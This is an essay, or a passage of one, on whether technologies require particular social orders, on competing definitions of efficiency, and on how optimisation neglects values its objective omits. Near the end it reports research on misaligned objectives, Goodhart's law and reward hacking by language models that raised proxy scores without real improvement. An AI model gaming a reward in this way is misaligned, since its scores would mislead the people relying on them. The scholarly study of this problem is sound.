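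The claim about nuclear power in the table comes from the environmentalist Denis Hayes. Winner explains how such a requirement could spread from a power station to the rest of society. If reactors come to run on recycled plutonium, terrorists or criminals might steal some. To prevent theft or recover stolen material, governments might turn to background checks, informers and wiretapping, which would affect ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. The lawyer Russell Ayres wrote in 1975 that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. This is a prediction about how officials and courts would respond to danger, and they might respond differently. Winner accepts that nothing is required in an absolute sense, but he worries that once the plants exist, people will find it reasonable to adapt social life to them. This pattern is related to what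 he elsewhere calls reverse adaptation.

### A test for claims of necessity

We can test a claim that a technology requires a particular social order by asking whether people organised in another way could run it. If they could, we need to know how much money, output or safety they would give up, and who decides whether that loss is acceptable.

The bomb passes this test well. A country could let a large assembly control its weapons, or give each local commander a free hand, and the weapons would still explode. But this would increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, or of weapons that fail to deter anyone, and most people exposed to those risks would presumably refuse to accept them. The chain of command is therefore necessary because of that judgement as well as physics, though the judgement is hard to dispute. A country without the bomb does not need the chain of command.

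It is harder to say whether railways require hierarchy. The historian Alfred Chandler argued in *The Visible Hand* that American railways needed large administrative hierarchies to coordinate trains, repairs and staff over long distances. Small family firms, which had previously dominated business, could not do this in most cases, but that does not show that every alternative to hierarchy would fail. Defenders of workers' control cite car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia, and Winner leaves the question open.

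In Winner's account of Chandler, large systems need this kind of organisation to work "effectively, efficiently, quickly, and safely". Someone has to set the standard for each of these. Passengers may insist on safety and still accept a slower or more expensive service so that railway workers can have a say in running it. People who give the stock reply that Winner quotes, "That's no way to run a railroad", assume that the workers' say isn't worth the delay or expense. If the hierarchy is necessary only for keeping costs down, the alternative is ruled out because people value efficiency.

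Keeping the hand-pickers instead of buying tomato harvesters would have cost growers an estimated five to seven dollars a ton. The growers who bought machines evidently thought this too much, but it was the pickers who lost their jobs. Farmworkers later went to court to stop the university from spending public money on research on such machines. Winner says that the harvester's size and price are compatible only with highly concentrated growing, but he does not discuss whether small growers might have shared a machine, so his figures do not establish that large farms were necessary.

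The answer can also change with the circumstances. Winner accepts Plato's view that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but points out that a docked ship needs only a caretaker. With plutonium, the timing of the decision matters most. Before anyone builds the recycling plants, a country that wants to avoid the surveillance can choose another source of energy and pay any extra cost. After a theft, avoiding the surveillance would mean leaving the plutonium with whoever stole it.

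## What efficiency is, and whether it is a value

If railways need a hierarchy only to run efficiently, the strength of that need depends on what efficiency is. The economist Herbert Simon treated efficiency as a neutral way to compare the means to any goal. If he was right, efficiency cannot displace the values a system serves, because it is not itself a goal. Some critics answer that efficiency favours whatever people can measure, and others say it is a form of control.

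### The engineer's definition and two from economics

Engineers define the efficiency of an engine as the useful energy it delivers divided by the energy it takes in. A bus engine that burns fuel containing 100 units of energy and delivers 35 of them to the driveshaft is 35 per cent efficient. The historian Jennifer Alexander explains in *The Concept of Efficiency* that physics limits this ratio. A machine cannot create energy, and whenever it converts energy from one form to another, some escapes as heat that nobody can recover.

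The definition depends on a judgement about what is "useful". The economist Paul Heyne, in *Efficiency*, points out that in purely physical terms every process is perfectly efficient, since all the energy that goes in comes out in some form. The bus engine is only 35 per cent efficient because we don't count its heat as useful. In winter some of that heat warms the passengers, and if we count 10 units of it as useful, the same engine is 45 per cent efficient. Heyne concludes that "technical efficiency" is a meaningless term. That goes too far, because once people agree to count only the energy at the driveshaft, the 35 per cent is a physical fact that anyone can check.

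Economists judge efficiency by comparing the value of what people get with the value of what they give up. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient, after the engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose a bus driver on the early shift would prefer the late one, and a colleague on the late shift would prefer the early one. Their roster is inefficient because both would gain by swapping.

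Most policies harm someone, so economists often use a looser test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. Suppose that moving a bus stop is worth $500 to passengers and costs a shopkeeper $300 in lost trade. The move passes because the passengers could pay the shopkeeper $300 and still be $200 better off. The move is an improvement on Pareto's definition only if the shopkeeper actually gets the money.

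José Manuel de Cózar-Escalante, in an article also called *Efficiency*, imagines a public budget of $100 divided between education and airports. Moving $10 from airports to scholarships for poor students would harm air travellers, so he says that the Pareto criterion counts against it. But the criterion doesn't count for or against the move, because both budgets may be Pareto-efficient and nothing in the definition ranks one above the other. His complaint still applies to an official who approves only changes that harm nobody, since that official will keep the existing budget however unfair it is.

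### From divine power to machines and management

Medieval philosophers inherited Aristotle's idea of an efficient cause, the agent that produces a change. Thomas Aquinas and others described God as the efficient cause of the world. In this tradition, Alexander writes, efficiency meant having enough power to bring something about, and nobody measured it. During industrialisation, people came to see efficiency as something they could achieve themselves. They also began to use the word more strictly, to mean using just enough resources to do a job.

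The change began with machines. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton built model waterwheels to find out how much work a given flow of water could do. He compared the weight of the water and the height it fell with the weight the wheel could lift and how far. At best, 100 kilograms of water falling three metres could lift 100 kilograms by three metres, so a wheel that lifts only 60 kilograms that far is 60 per cent efficient. Smeaton found that wheels filled from above did about twice as much work as wheels pushed from below by the stream. He called the result "mechanical effect". About a century later, the Glasgow engineer W. J. M. Rankine gave efficiency its mechanical definition, the ratio of effect to energy used.

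The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia repeated such tests on a large scale, carrying out 1,381 waterwheel experiments in 1830, according to Sutton's (2009) review of Alexander's book *The Mantra of Efficiency*. By the early twentieth century consultants were applying the idea of efficiency to people. In 1910 Harrington Emerson told a hearing on the American railroads that efficiency measures could save the railroads a million dollars a day. Within five years the word "efficiency" was appearing in headlines, advertisements and church bulletins, and consultants in Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" were writing guides to personal efficiency.

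As the word "efficiency" spread, people applied it to ratios that have no natural ceiling. Alexander takes from Walter Polakov, an engineer of Taylor's time, the idea of an "arbitrary" efficiency, in which somebody picks a standard and calls it 100 per cent. Polakov set the standard for potatoes at 100 bushels an acre, so Wyoming, with 200 bushels, was 200 per cent efficient. An agency that judges its buses by passengers per dollar is using a measure of this kind, because it has to choose what to count and physics doesn't determine the choice.

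### Two bus plans

Suppose that a city can afford either of two networks. They cost the same, but plan B reaches more people who have no car.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Trips per day | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Trips by people without a car | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost per trip | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost per trip by a person without a car | $20.00 | $6.67 |

Plan A is more efficient if the output is all trips, and plan B is more efficient if it is only trips by people without a car. Both calculations are correct, and better data would not settle which plan is more efficient.

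The city could count both groups but give more weight to people without a car, counting each of their trips as *w* ordinary trips. Plan A then produces 9,000 + 1,000*w* units of output, and plan B produces 5,000 + 3,000*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 2, so plan B is more efficient if and only if a trip by someone without a car is worth more than twice as much as any other trip. The agency's accounts do not contain that number. Goodwin makes a similar point about whole economies in *Is efficiency always the goal?* Policies that produce the most health, fairness or ecological sustainability from given resources may differ greatly from those that produce the most market value.

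### The view that efficiency has no content of its own

In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon held that the efficient choice is the one that produces the largest result from given resources. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (2014) reports in *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?* that Simon considered the concept completely neutral, since people decide what benefits they want and efficiency gets them those benefits at the least cost. The two bus plans fit this view well, because Simon's rule selects plan A if the city wants trips and plan B if it wants mobility for people without cars.

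On Simon's view, efficiency in general is not separable in thought from people's purposes, because nobody can calculate an efficiency ratio without saying what the output is. But a particular efficiency can be separable in thought from a particular purpose. For example, someone can calculate passengers per dollar without considering whether people can get to the clinic.

Simon's rule also differs from seeking the best ratio of results to cost. A single bus on the busiest street might carry 1,000 trips a day for $1,000, which is cheaper per trip than either plan. A manager who cared only about cost per trip would run that bus and cancel the rest. Simon's rule avoids this by fixing the resources first and then choosing the option that achieves the most with them.

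Neutrality also depends on someone setting the goal before the calculation begins. In *PPBS*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) distinguished "pure efficiency", in which a technician meets a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed efficiency", in which an analyst changes the objective to suit the available resources. Changing it may be reasonable, since whether a goal is worth pursuing can depend on its cost. But an analyst who decides that the city can accept fewer trips by people without cars is choosing between ends, and Simon's neutrality does not apply to that choice.

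In *Equity versus efficiency* (1990), Julian Le Grand applied the same idea to the common claim that governments must trade fairness against efficiency. He argued that efficiency concerns how well a policy achieves its primary goals, which may include fairness, and is not itself a goal on the same level. A government therefore cannot trade efficiency against those goals, although it can trade one of them against another.

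Le Grand discusses a campaign against smoking that lengthens lives in every group but helps the well-off most, because they respond more readily to the message. The goals in conflict are longer lives on average and a smaller gap between rich and poor. If people say the campaign promotes efficiency at the expense of fairness, they are using "efficiency" as a name for the first goal. Similarly, a city that moves from plan A to plan B loses 4,000 trips by people with cars and gains 2,000 by people without. An official who calls plan B fairer but less efficient has already decided to count all trips equally.

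Economists can reply that they use "efficiency" in a definite sense. According to *The ethics of efficiency* (2007), they generally ask whether an economy produces the most market output it can from given resources, and regard this as a value-neutral matter. On that definition the conflict can be real, since a social security benefit that reduces poverty may also discourage work and so reduce output. Le Grand can accept this, but his argument implies that market output is then one of the goals, and that somebody has to defend it against the others. Calling it "efficiency" makes that defence seem unnecessary, because hardly anyone favours waste. *Equity, social justice and the ‘efficient economy’* (2024) similarly objects that it is bizarre to describe taking fairness seriously as a waste.

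### Mintzberg on measurement

Mintzberg's objection, first published in 1982, is that efficiency in practice means measurable efficiency. When people hear that a restaurant is efficient, most think of quick service and few think of the food. When they hear that a house is efficient, they think of its energy consumption, although hardly anyone buys a house for that.

Mintzberg expects this to bias decisions in several ways. Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so managers cut costs and overlook the benefits they lose, as when governments spend less on schools without an adequate measure of what children learn. Economic costs are easier to measure than social ones, so a factory can seem efficient while it pollutes the air. Economic benefits are also easier to measure than social benefits, and he thinks this encourages an economic outlook to the detriment of social life.

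His restaurant and house examples are evidence of what a word brings to mind. They do not show that restaurant owners neglect their cooking, and he gives no figures for the schools. But the bus agency example shows how the bias could arise. The agency's fareboxes count every trip, so it can calculate the $2.00 and $2.50 figures at no extra cost. It needs a passenger survey to calculate the $20.00 and $6.67 figures, because fareboxes do not record who owns a car. If the agency never pays for a survey, plan A will look like the efficient plan, even to planners who care most about people without cars.

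We can test whether this bias is a built-in value by asking what would happen if somebody measured something else. Once the agency has its survey, it can rank plan B first without changing its idea of efficiency, so the bias is not part of the concept. If the agency has merely never thought of a survey, the bias is only a habit. But if the national government pays the agency by its farebox count and provides no money for surveys, the agency will tend to favour plan A whatever its present staff want. The bias is then a built-in value of the funding scheme. It is still separable in design, because the government could pay for a survey and change the formula.

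The direction of the bias also varies more than Mintzberg's remark about cutting costs suggests. A transit agency can easily count trips, which are a benefit, from its fareboxes, but the hours passengers spend waiting are a cost that appears in no budget. The agency may therefore overrate its service and see no reason to cut it.

### Alexander on control

Alexander finds a value in the concept of efficiency itself. She distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness, which people can often achieve by pouring resources into a problem. Efficient action requires matching resources precisely to the task, so somebody has to observe the process closely and direct it. She therefore denies that efficiency is merely a means to other goals, and says that its end is "the mastery of the process itself".

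Her evidence begins with machines. Smeaton designed his model to minimise splashing and turbulence. Gérard-Joseph Christian, who directed a technical conservatory in Paris, thought that the perfect machine would produce the greatest effect from the least fuel, and that this required everything except the working parts to stay still. Alexander concludes that the most efficient machine is the most thoroughly controlled.

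Alexander also discusses American slavery. In 1974 the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations had been efficient, and credited this to the slaves' work ethic and to good treatment by their masters. Fifteen years later, after severe criticism, Fogel concluded that the efficiency had come from brutally enforced gang labour. He also admitted he had been wrong to assume that efficiency was good in itself. Alexander adds that the owners' profits depended on keeping the slaves in order.

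But if mastery were the purpose of efficiency, people who sought efficiency would want control even where it lowered the ratio of output to resources. Smeaton reduced splashing because it wasted the force of the water. Engineers design petrol engines to create turbulence in the cylinders, because it mixes the fuel with air and helps it burn. Alexander could call planned turbulence another form of control, but "control" would then cover anything that raises the ratio, and her claim would lose most of its content.

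Markets are another difficulty for her. In one of Heyne's examples, a florist, a restaurateur and others bid for a corner lot, and the owner accepts the highest offer. Economists call the result efficient even though nobody has mastered the process that allocates the town's land, however closely each bidder may control a business.

Alexander's history better supports a narrower claim about management. A manager cannot calculate output per hour of labour without recording both the output and the hours worked, and these records usually give the manager some power over workers. Some surveillance is therefore built into management by such ratios, and designers can limit it but not eliminate it. For example, a bus agency can count the passengers on each route without timing its drivers' breaks.

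Alexander also argues that, because of its history, efficiency isn't an empty shell that people can fill with any values they like. The history helps to explain why "efficient" sounds like praise even before anyone has named the output, though it does not fix what people mean by the word now. An engineer who measures fuel consumption is not referring to the power of God. In the 1920s a German national board, the Reichskuratorium für Wirtschaftlichkeit, offered scientific measurements of efficiency as a non-political solution to social conflict. Anyone who accepted the offer would still have had to decide whose gains and losses to measure.

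The plantations seemed efficient only because the calculation left out the harm to the slaves. A defender of Simon can point this out, but it is not a sufficient answer, because most people would condemn slavery even if the owners' profits had outweighed that harm.

### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that judges should decide cases to maximise society's wealth. He measured wealth by what people are willing to pay for things, or would accept to give up things they own. His proposal comes close to making Kaldor-Hicks efficiency the goal of the law, since the winners from a change that raises total wealth could in principle compensate the losers.

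The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, answered with an example. Derek has a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society is now a dollar wealthier by Posner's measure, and Dworkin asked whether it is better in any respect for that reason alone. In a second version, Derek is poor and sick, and would sell a book that comforts him only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer still adds a dollar to society's wealth.

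Dworkin claimed that a gain in wealth has no value in itself, so there is nothing for the injustice to Derek to outweigh. A critic of Posner who said only that justice is more important than wealth would still allow that the extra dollar counts for something, even though the injustice outweighs it.

In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) still held that his principle explains many rules of the common law, which judges develop from case to case, and that it is an ethically attractive guide to social policy. The first claim does not answer Dworkin, because judges may have increased wealth even if wealth is not good in itself. The ethical claim needs a further argument, and in another article that year Posner appealed to consent. He said that people who buy a lottery ticket and lose have consented to the loss. Drivers might similarly accept an accident rule that sometimes goes against them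 if it lowers everyone's insurance costs. But Derek took no such gamble, and he cannot expect to gain from a rule that lets tyrants take his books.

Dworkin's question was whether the transfer would improve anything if it happened. A defender of Posner could point out that Derek and Amartya can easily bargain with each other, so a court that wanted to maximise wealth would have no reason to interfere, but this only shows that the story is unlikely.

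The best defence of economic efficiency, which Heyne gives, is that wealth pays for medicine, comfort, leisure and much else that people value. Critics imagine a rich widow who outbids the mother of an undernourished infant for milk because she wants to wash her diamonds in it. Heyne calls the example strained, because the pursuit of efficiency almost always makes milk available to both. He also says that efficiency is not the highest good. Dworkin could accept all of this, since it gives wealth only instrumental value. Anyone who relies on this defence therefore has to check that efficiency does provide for people like the infant.

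### Whether avoiding waste is good in itself

Suppose someone proposes a plan C, which also costs $20,000 a day but carries only 7,500 trips, 2,500 of them by people without a car. Plan B carries just as many trips by people with cars and 500 more by people without. Plan C is therefore wasteful however much weight the city gives to each group, as long as it gives some weight to people without cars. This is the least controversial use of efficiency, because it doesn't require anyone to balance one group's trips against another's. But plan C is bad because the city loses 500 trips a day that it could have had for the same money, and we can explain that loss without supposing that waste is a further evil.

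To find out whether waste is bad in itself, we need a case where avoiding it would help nobody. If a cook throws away leftovers that no person or animal could have eaten, some people would still disapprove, but they may be thinking of the cook's carelessness, which could do harm on another day. If a landowner fells an ancient oak and leaves it to rot, many people would say something valuable has been lost, probably meaning the oak itself.

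The efficient pursuit of bad purposes is a stronger reason to doubt that efficiency is good in itself. De Cózar-Escalante reports Carl Mitcham's "efficiency fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is efficient. He adds that people in the twentieth century pursued many unethical goals with "bloodcurdling efficiency". If efficiency were always good in itself, the speed of the furnaces in the Nazi death camps would count in their favour, even if other considerations outweighed it, and hardly anyone would accept that.

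Someone can still hold that efficiency is good for its own sake when the purpose is good. An engineer who admires a waterwheel for turning without a splash may value its efficiency as well as the flour it grinds, and mathematicians admire a short proof even when they don't need to save time. Korsgaard's distinctions allow people to value a thing as an end even though its goodness depends on something else. On this view, a planner can reasonably take pleasure in plan A's low cost per trip, but she would still need another reason to choose it over plan B, because the two plans differ in whom they serve.

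## How optimisation treats what its objective leaves out

A transport agency choosing among thousands of possible bus timetables will probably use a computer to find the best one. If critics are right that the computer will sacrifice any value missing from its objective, good intentions will not protect that value unless somebody changes the problem the computer solves. The dispute is therefore mainly about separation in design.

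### The form of an optimisation problem

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form of an optimisation problem, which in short is:

Maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*(*x*) = 0.

The decision variable, *x*, is a list of numbers that somebody can choose. The objective function, *f*, gives each choice a score. There may be any number of constraints, *g* and *h*, which rule out some choices. The solution is the remaining choice with the highest score.

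Suppose an agency has 100 bus-hours a day, a bus-hour being one bus running for one hour, to divide between a trunk route that carries 60 trips per bus-hour and an outlying route that carries 20. The decision variable is the number of hours on each route, the objective is the total number of trips, and the constraint is that the hours add up to 100. The best plan puts all 100 hours on the trunk route and carries 6,000 trips. The outlying route gets no service, even though a trip there counts as much as a trip on the trunk route, because each hour moved to it would lose 40 trips.

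The council might then require at least 20 hours on the outlying route. The best plan then has exactly 20 hours there, with 4,800 trips on the trunk route and 400 on the outlying one, or 5,200 in all. A twenty-first hour would reduce the total by another 40 trips and add nothing to the score.

This all-or-nothing result depends on every trunk hour carrying 60 trips. In practice, extra buses on a busy street attract fewer and fewer extra passengers. If each trunk hour brought half a trip less than the one before, the eighty-first would bring only 20, and the outlying route would get about 20 hours without any requirement. But it would get them only because of the trips they produce. If half its passengers moved away, the best plan would return all 20 hours to the trunk route, however badly the remaining passengers needed the bus.

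### Why a constraint gets only the minimum

A constraint rules out some choices but gives no reason to prefer one permitted choice to another. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions therefore tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a profitable new tower will probably build the smallest number allowed.

A city can provide transport by hiring private companies, which maximise profit subject to a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods. Or it can run a public agency, which maximises access subject to a budget. Both approaches take account of access and cost, but they may lead to very different levels of access.

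Suppose that one agency maximises trips but must run at least 20 bus-hours on the outlying route, while another maximises bus-hours on that route but must carry at least 5,200 trips. The table shows when their choices differ, giving the hours each would run on the outlying route as its budget changes.

| Objective | Requirement | With 90 bus-hours | With 100 bus-hours | With 110 bus-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
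| Most trips | At least 20 outlying hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Most outlying hours | At least 5,200 trips | 5 | 20 | 35 |

With 100 bus-hours, the two agencies run the same timetable. If each gets 10 more, the agency that maximises trips puts them all on the trunk route. The agency that maximises outlying hours puts all 10 on the outlying route and moves another 5 there from the trunk route, because it can lose some trips and still keep up its ridership. If each loses 10 hours instead, the agency that maximises outlying hours has to cut its outlying service to 5 hours to keep up its ridership, while the other still has to run 20 outlying hours.

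Laufer and colleagues are right that a constraint can do little to promote a value, but it protects a value well when money is short. They also warn against turning every value into an objective, since a carmaker that cared only about safety would build a car that never moved.

### The value judgements at each step

Laufer and colleagues divide the use of optimisation into modelling, measurement, computing and application, and argue that each step involves value judgements.

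Whoever chooses a model's objective decides whose benefits count and how much. They also choose the decision variable, which limits the questions the model can address. The bus problem covers how to divide 100 hours, but not whether 100 hours is enough. Modellers may also split one decision into several. A highway authority might first decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set its tolls, even though the tolls affect how many people drive and therefore how useful the reserved lanes are.

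In measurement, somebody decides what will represent each thing in the model. A transit model might describe a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level, and omit everything else about it. A more serious example is an algorithm that helps allocate care among 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict the future cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need, in effect judging that spending was a good enough sign of need. Black patients have historically had less access to care, and the algorithm systematically recommended extra resources for too few of them.

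When an exact problem is too hard to solve, programmers can relax it, which means replacing it with an easier problem that permits more choices, or they can use an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal answer. They must then judge how much of the benefit they can give up for speed. If an algorithm guarantees only 90 per cent of the best score, the agency might get 4,680 trips instead of 5,200. If a programmer relaxes the problem by dropping the 20-hour rule, the computer may return a plan with no outlying route.

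When an optimisation method is applied, somebody decides to act on its answer. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, since we can always narrow the choices and adjust the objective until that decision comes out best. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst plan the optimal one. Calling a timetable optimal therefore does not justify it until we know what it is optimal for.

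An optimised decision is therefore not neutral just because a computer calculated it. This does not show that optimisation favours any particular value, and Laufer and colleagues do not claim that the judgements are always bad.

### Why omitted values fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show mathematically what happens to values that an objective omits. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can change the world only through a robot whose objective mentions just some of them. They attribute such omissions to designers' mistakes, the difficulty of measuring some values and the cost of engineering. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compares incomplete objectives to contracts, whose writers also have to translate what they intend into terms that somebody can implement.

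The crucial assumption is that every attribute uses some of the same limited capacity, so lowering any one makes room to raise another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level. Suppose that some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without reducing the score on the objective, then use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would improve the score, so the robot's changes could not yet have settled. The outlying bus route loses its last hour of service for the same reason.

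Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result isn't surprising and may not even be bad, since the gains could outweigh the losses. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person must eventually end up worse off, with no limit on how much worse. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. The first condition holds if, among other things, each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes, with that value approaching zero.

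The paper illustrates the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the levels of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

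Suppose that no level can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. The algorithm raises revenue and engagement together and takes equally from the other two. The total first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. The algorithm then continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1. The score on the objective rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

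The first theorem fits the bus example well, but the second fits less well because the outlying route cannot have fewer than zero hours, so its passengers can lose at most 400 trips a day. If those trips include the only way to reach a clinic, losing them may still be a disaster for some passengers.

The argument also depends on the assumption of a shared limit. Suppose that the city wants cleaner air and that new bus passengers leave their cars at home. An agency that maximises trips then improves the air even though its objective omits air quality, and letting the air get dirtier would not free up any bus-hours. Optimisation drives down omitted values that compete with the objective for resources, but it may leave others unaffected or even promote them.

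### Goodhart's law

An objective can also go wrong by including a poor measure of the right thing. Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark about monetary economics that Charles Goodhart made, Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised.

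One reason for the law is that whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick the largest error. If a faulty farebox counts each passenger a hundred times, an agency looking for its busiest route will choose the route with that farebox. Laufer and colleagues report that investors who tried Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best mix of assets found that it did worse than human judgement, and even than putting equal amounts into every asset. Philippe Jorion explained that the method gave too much weight to the assets whose returns analysts had estimated least accurately.

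A measure can be useful until somebody maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a program produces one of three answers. The reward combines how acceptable the answer is with an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the program gives it | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
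| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the program's ordinary output, a higher reward usually means a better answer, because the third answer is rare. The average acceptability is about 0.74, but it falls to 0.4 if the program always gives the answer with the highest reward.

Not every imperfect measure fails in this way. If every farebox reported ten passengers too many, the routes would still be ranked in the right order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about adding a constant to a reward, and concludes that an error's effect depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

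Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a measured score as the sum of the real goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal as we demand higher and higher scores. If both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance of the error, about 80 per cent of any increase in the required score is real improvement. Among the very highest scorers, the score hardly shows which are better, but pursuing a higher score still helps. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

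If extreme errors are much more common than extreme achievements, the highest scores mostly reflect errors. In one model, large errors also tend to occur where achievement of the goal is low. Demanding higher scores in that model drives expected achievement down to zero, its lowest value.

*Better Call Reward (2026)* describes training a language model for legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 calculations of the reward, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The training failed to achieve its purpose, but it did not steadily lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a study by Wahi (2026) in which a change to a prompt raised a measure of a language model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking the expected wording, but the model became no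 more precise at identifying defects.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which the gap between the proxy and the true reward grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. The true reward can still improve while the gap grows, at least for a while. Goodhart's law is therefore better read as a warning to check any measure that is being optimised than as a law without exceptions.

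### The values stated in machine-learning papers

Machine learning relies heavily on optimisation, since researchers usually train a model by minimising a measure of its errors. If working with optimisation leads people to value efficiency, the field's papers may show signs of it. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and noted every value that a sentence presented as desirable, marking up more than 3,500 sentences.

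Of the 100 papers, 96 included performance as a value, 89 included generalisation to new data or tasks, and 84 included efficiency. None mentioned autonomy or justice. Sixty-eight did not mention any need in society, and only four explained rigorously how the work would meet one. Two referred to possible harms.

The researchers mostly treated efficiency as a means to scale and performance. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued using few resources. More often, a faster method was attractive because it allowed larger models or more data.

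Pairs of annotators agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions about sentences. Their agreement on the values in each paper, corrected for chance, was moderate. They agreed more closely on which values were most common, so the overall ranking is more reliable than the values recorded for any single paper.

Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, so their sample is less representative of the field. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that choosing by citations favours corporate-funded work. In the sample, the share of papers with ties to companies nearly doubled between 2008–09 and 2018–19, to 79 per cent. The newest papers are from 2019, before the present generation of language models, so the counts are now historical.

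Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, examined many more papers in less depth, using word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in computer architecture and operating systems emphasised efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Abstracts that combined computing with other subjects, such as biology or ethics, were less likely to mention efficiency than those in traditional computer science. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods miss values that writers express subtly, and an abstract leaves out much of a paper. Still, the variation counts against the idea that technical methods produce one fixed set of values. Computer vision relies on optimisation at least as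 heavily as operating systems do, yet efficiency was not among the values its abstracts emphasised most.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined statements that researchers had to write about the wider effects of their work, and found that 90 of them, or 30 per cent, mentioned efficiency. Some researchers connected efficiency to a social outcome, such as giving more people access to a technique, but others implied that it was good without naming any outcome.

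### Whether optimisation makes efficiency the goal

The standard form does not require the objective to be efficiency. The bus agency could maximise trips on whichever route carries fewer. It would then run 25 hours on the trunk route and 75 on the outlying one, and each would carry 1,500 trips. This plan is optimal for that objective, although the total of 3,000 trips is half of what the network could carry.

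The plan is also efficient in Simon's neutral sense, since no other use of the 100 hours scores higher on the agency's chosen measure. Optimisation always seeks efficiency in this sense, but the critics need the stronger claim that it favours a particular measure of efficiency, such as passengers per dollar. Since an optimisation problem can have any objective, such a bias would have to come from what people can measure, what they can compute and what somebody will pay for.

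Measurement is the best supported of these explanations. Mintzberg's point that some benefits are easier to measure than others applies more strongly here, because a manager with a ridership report may still remember the patients on the outlying route, but a computer takes into account only the benefits that someone has put into the problem.

Computational difficulty explains why some values are missing from objectives, but it doesn't consistently favour efficiency over fairness. Laufer and colleagues say that researchers sometimes choose a measure of error simply because it is easy to work with, and a complicated idea of fairness may be hard to express in a form that a computer can handle. However, a computer can find the plan with equal ridership about as easily as the plan with the most trips.

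Providers of digital services probably leave some effects out of their objectives mainly because they do not pay for them. Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) argue in *POTs* that these services constantly experiment on their users to extract value for the provider. The services may also harm people who do not use them. Heavy use of navigation apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for every driver, and holiday lets can change rents and the make-up of a neighbourhood.

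Such companies often maximise something other than efficiency for the user. A social network that seeks the most attention will keep people online longer than they need to find what they came for. Whoever pays for a system tends to set its objective, which may be to save money at a bus agency but to take up more of people's time on a website.

Institutions also sometimes refuse to optimise. Laufer and colleagues quote a study of why many financial firms did not use optimisation to choose their investments, although it was available. The study's author thought the main reason was probably political, because using optimisation well would have meant reorganising the firm and how it managed investments. The people in charge can keep out a method that threatens their position, so they can presumably also insist on a different objective. The method therefore does not itself make efficiency the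 goal, though organisations that measure and pay for output often use it that way.

### Several objectives

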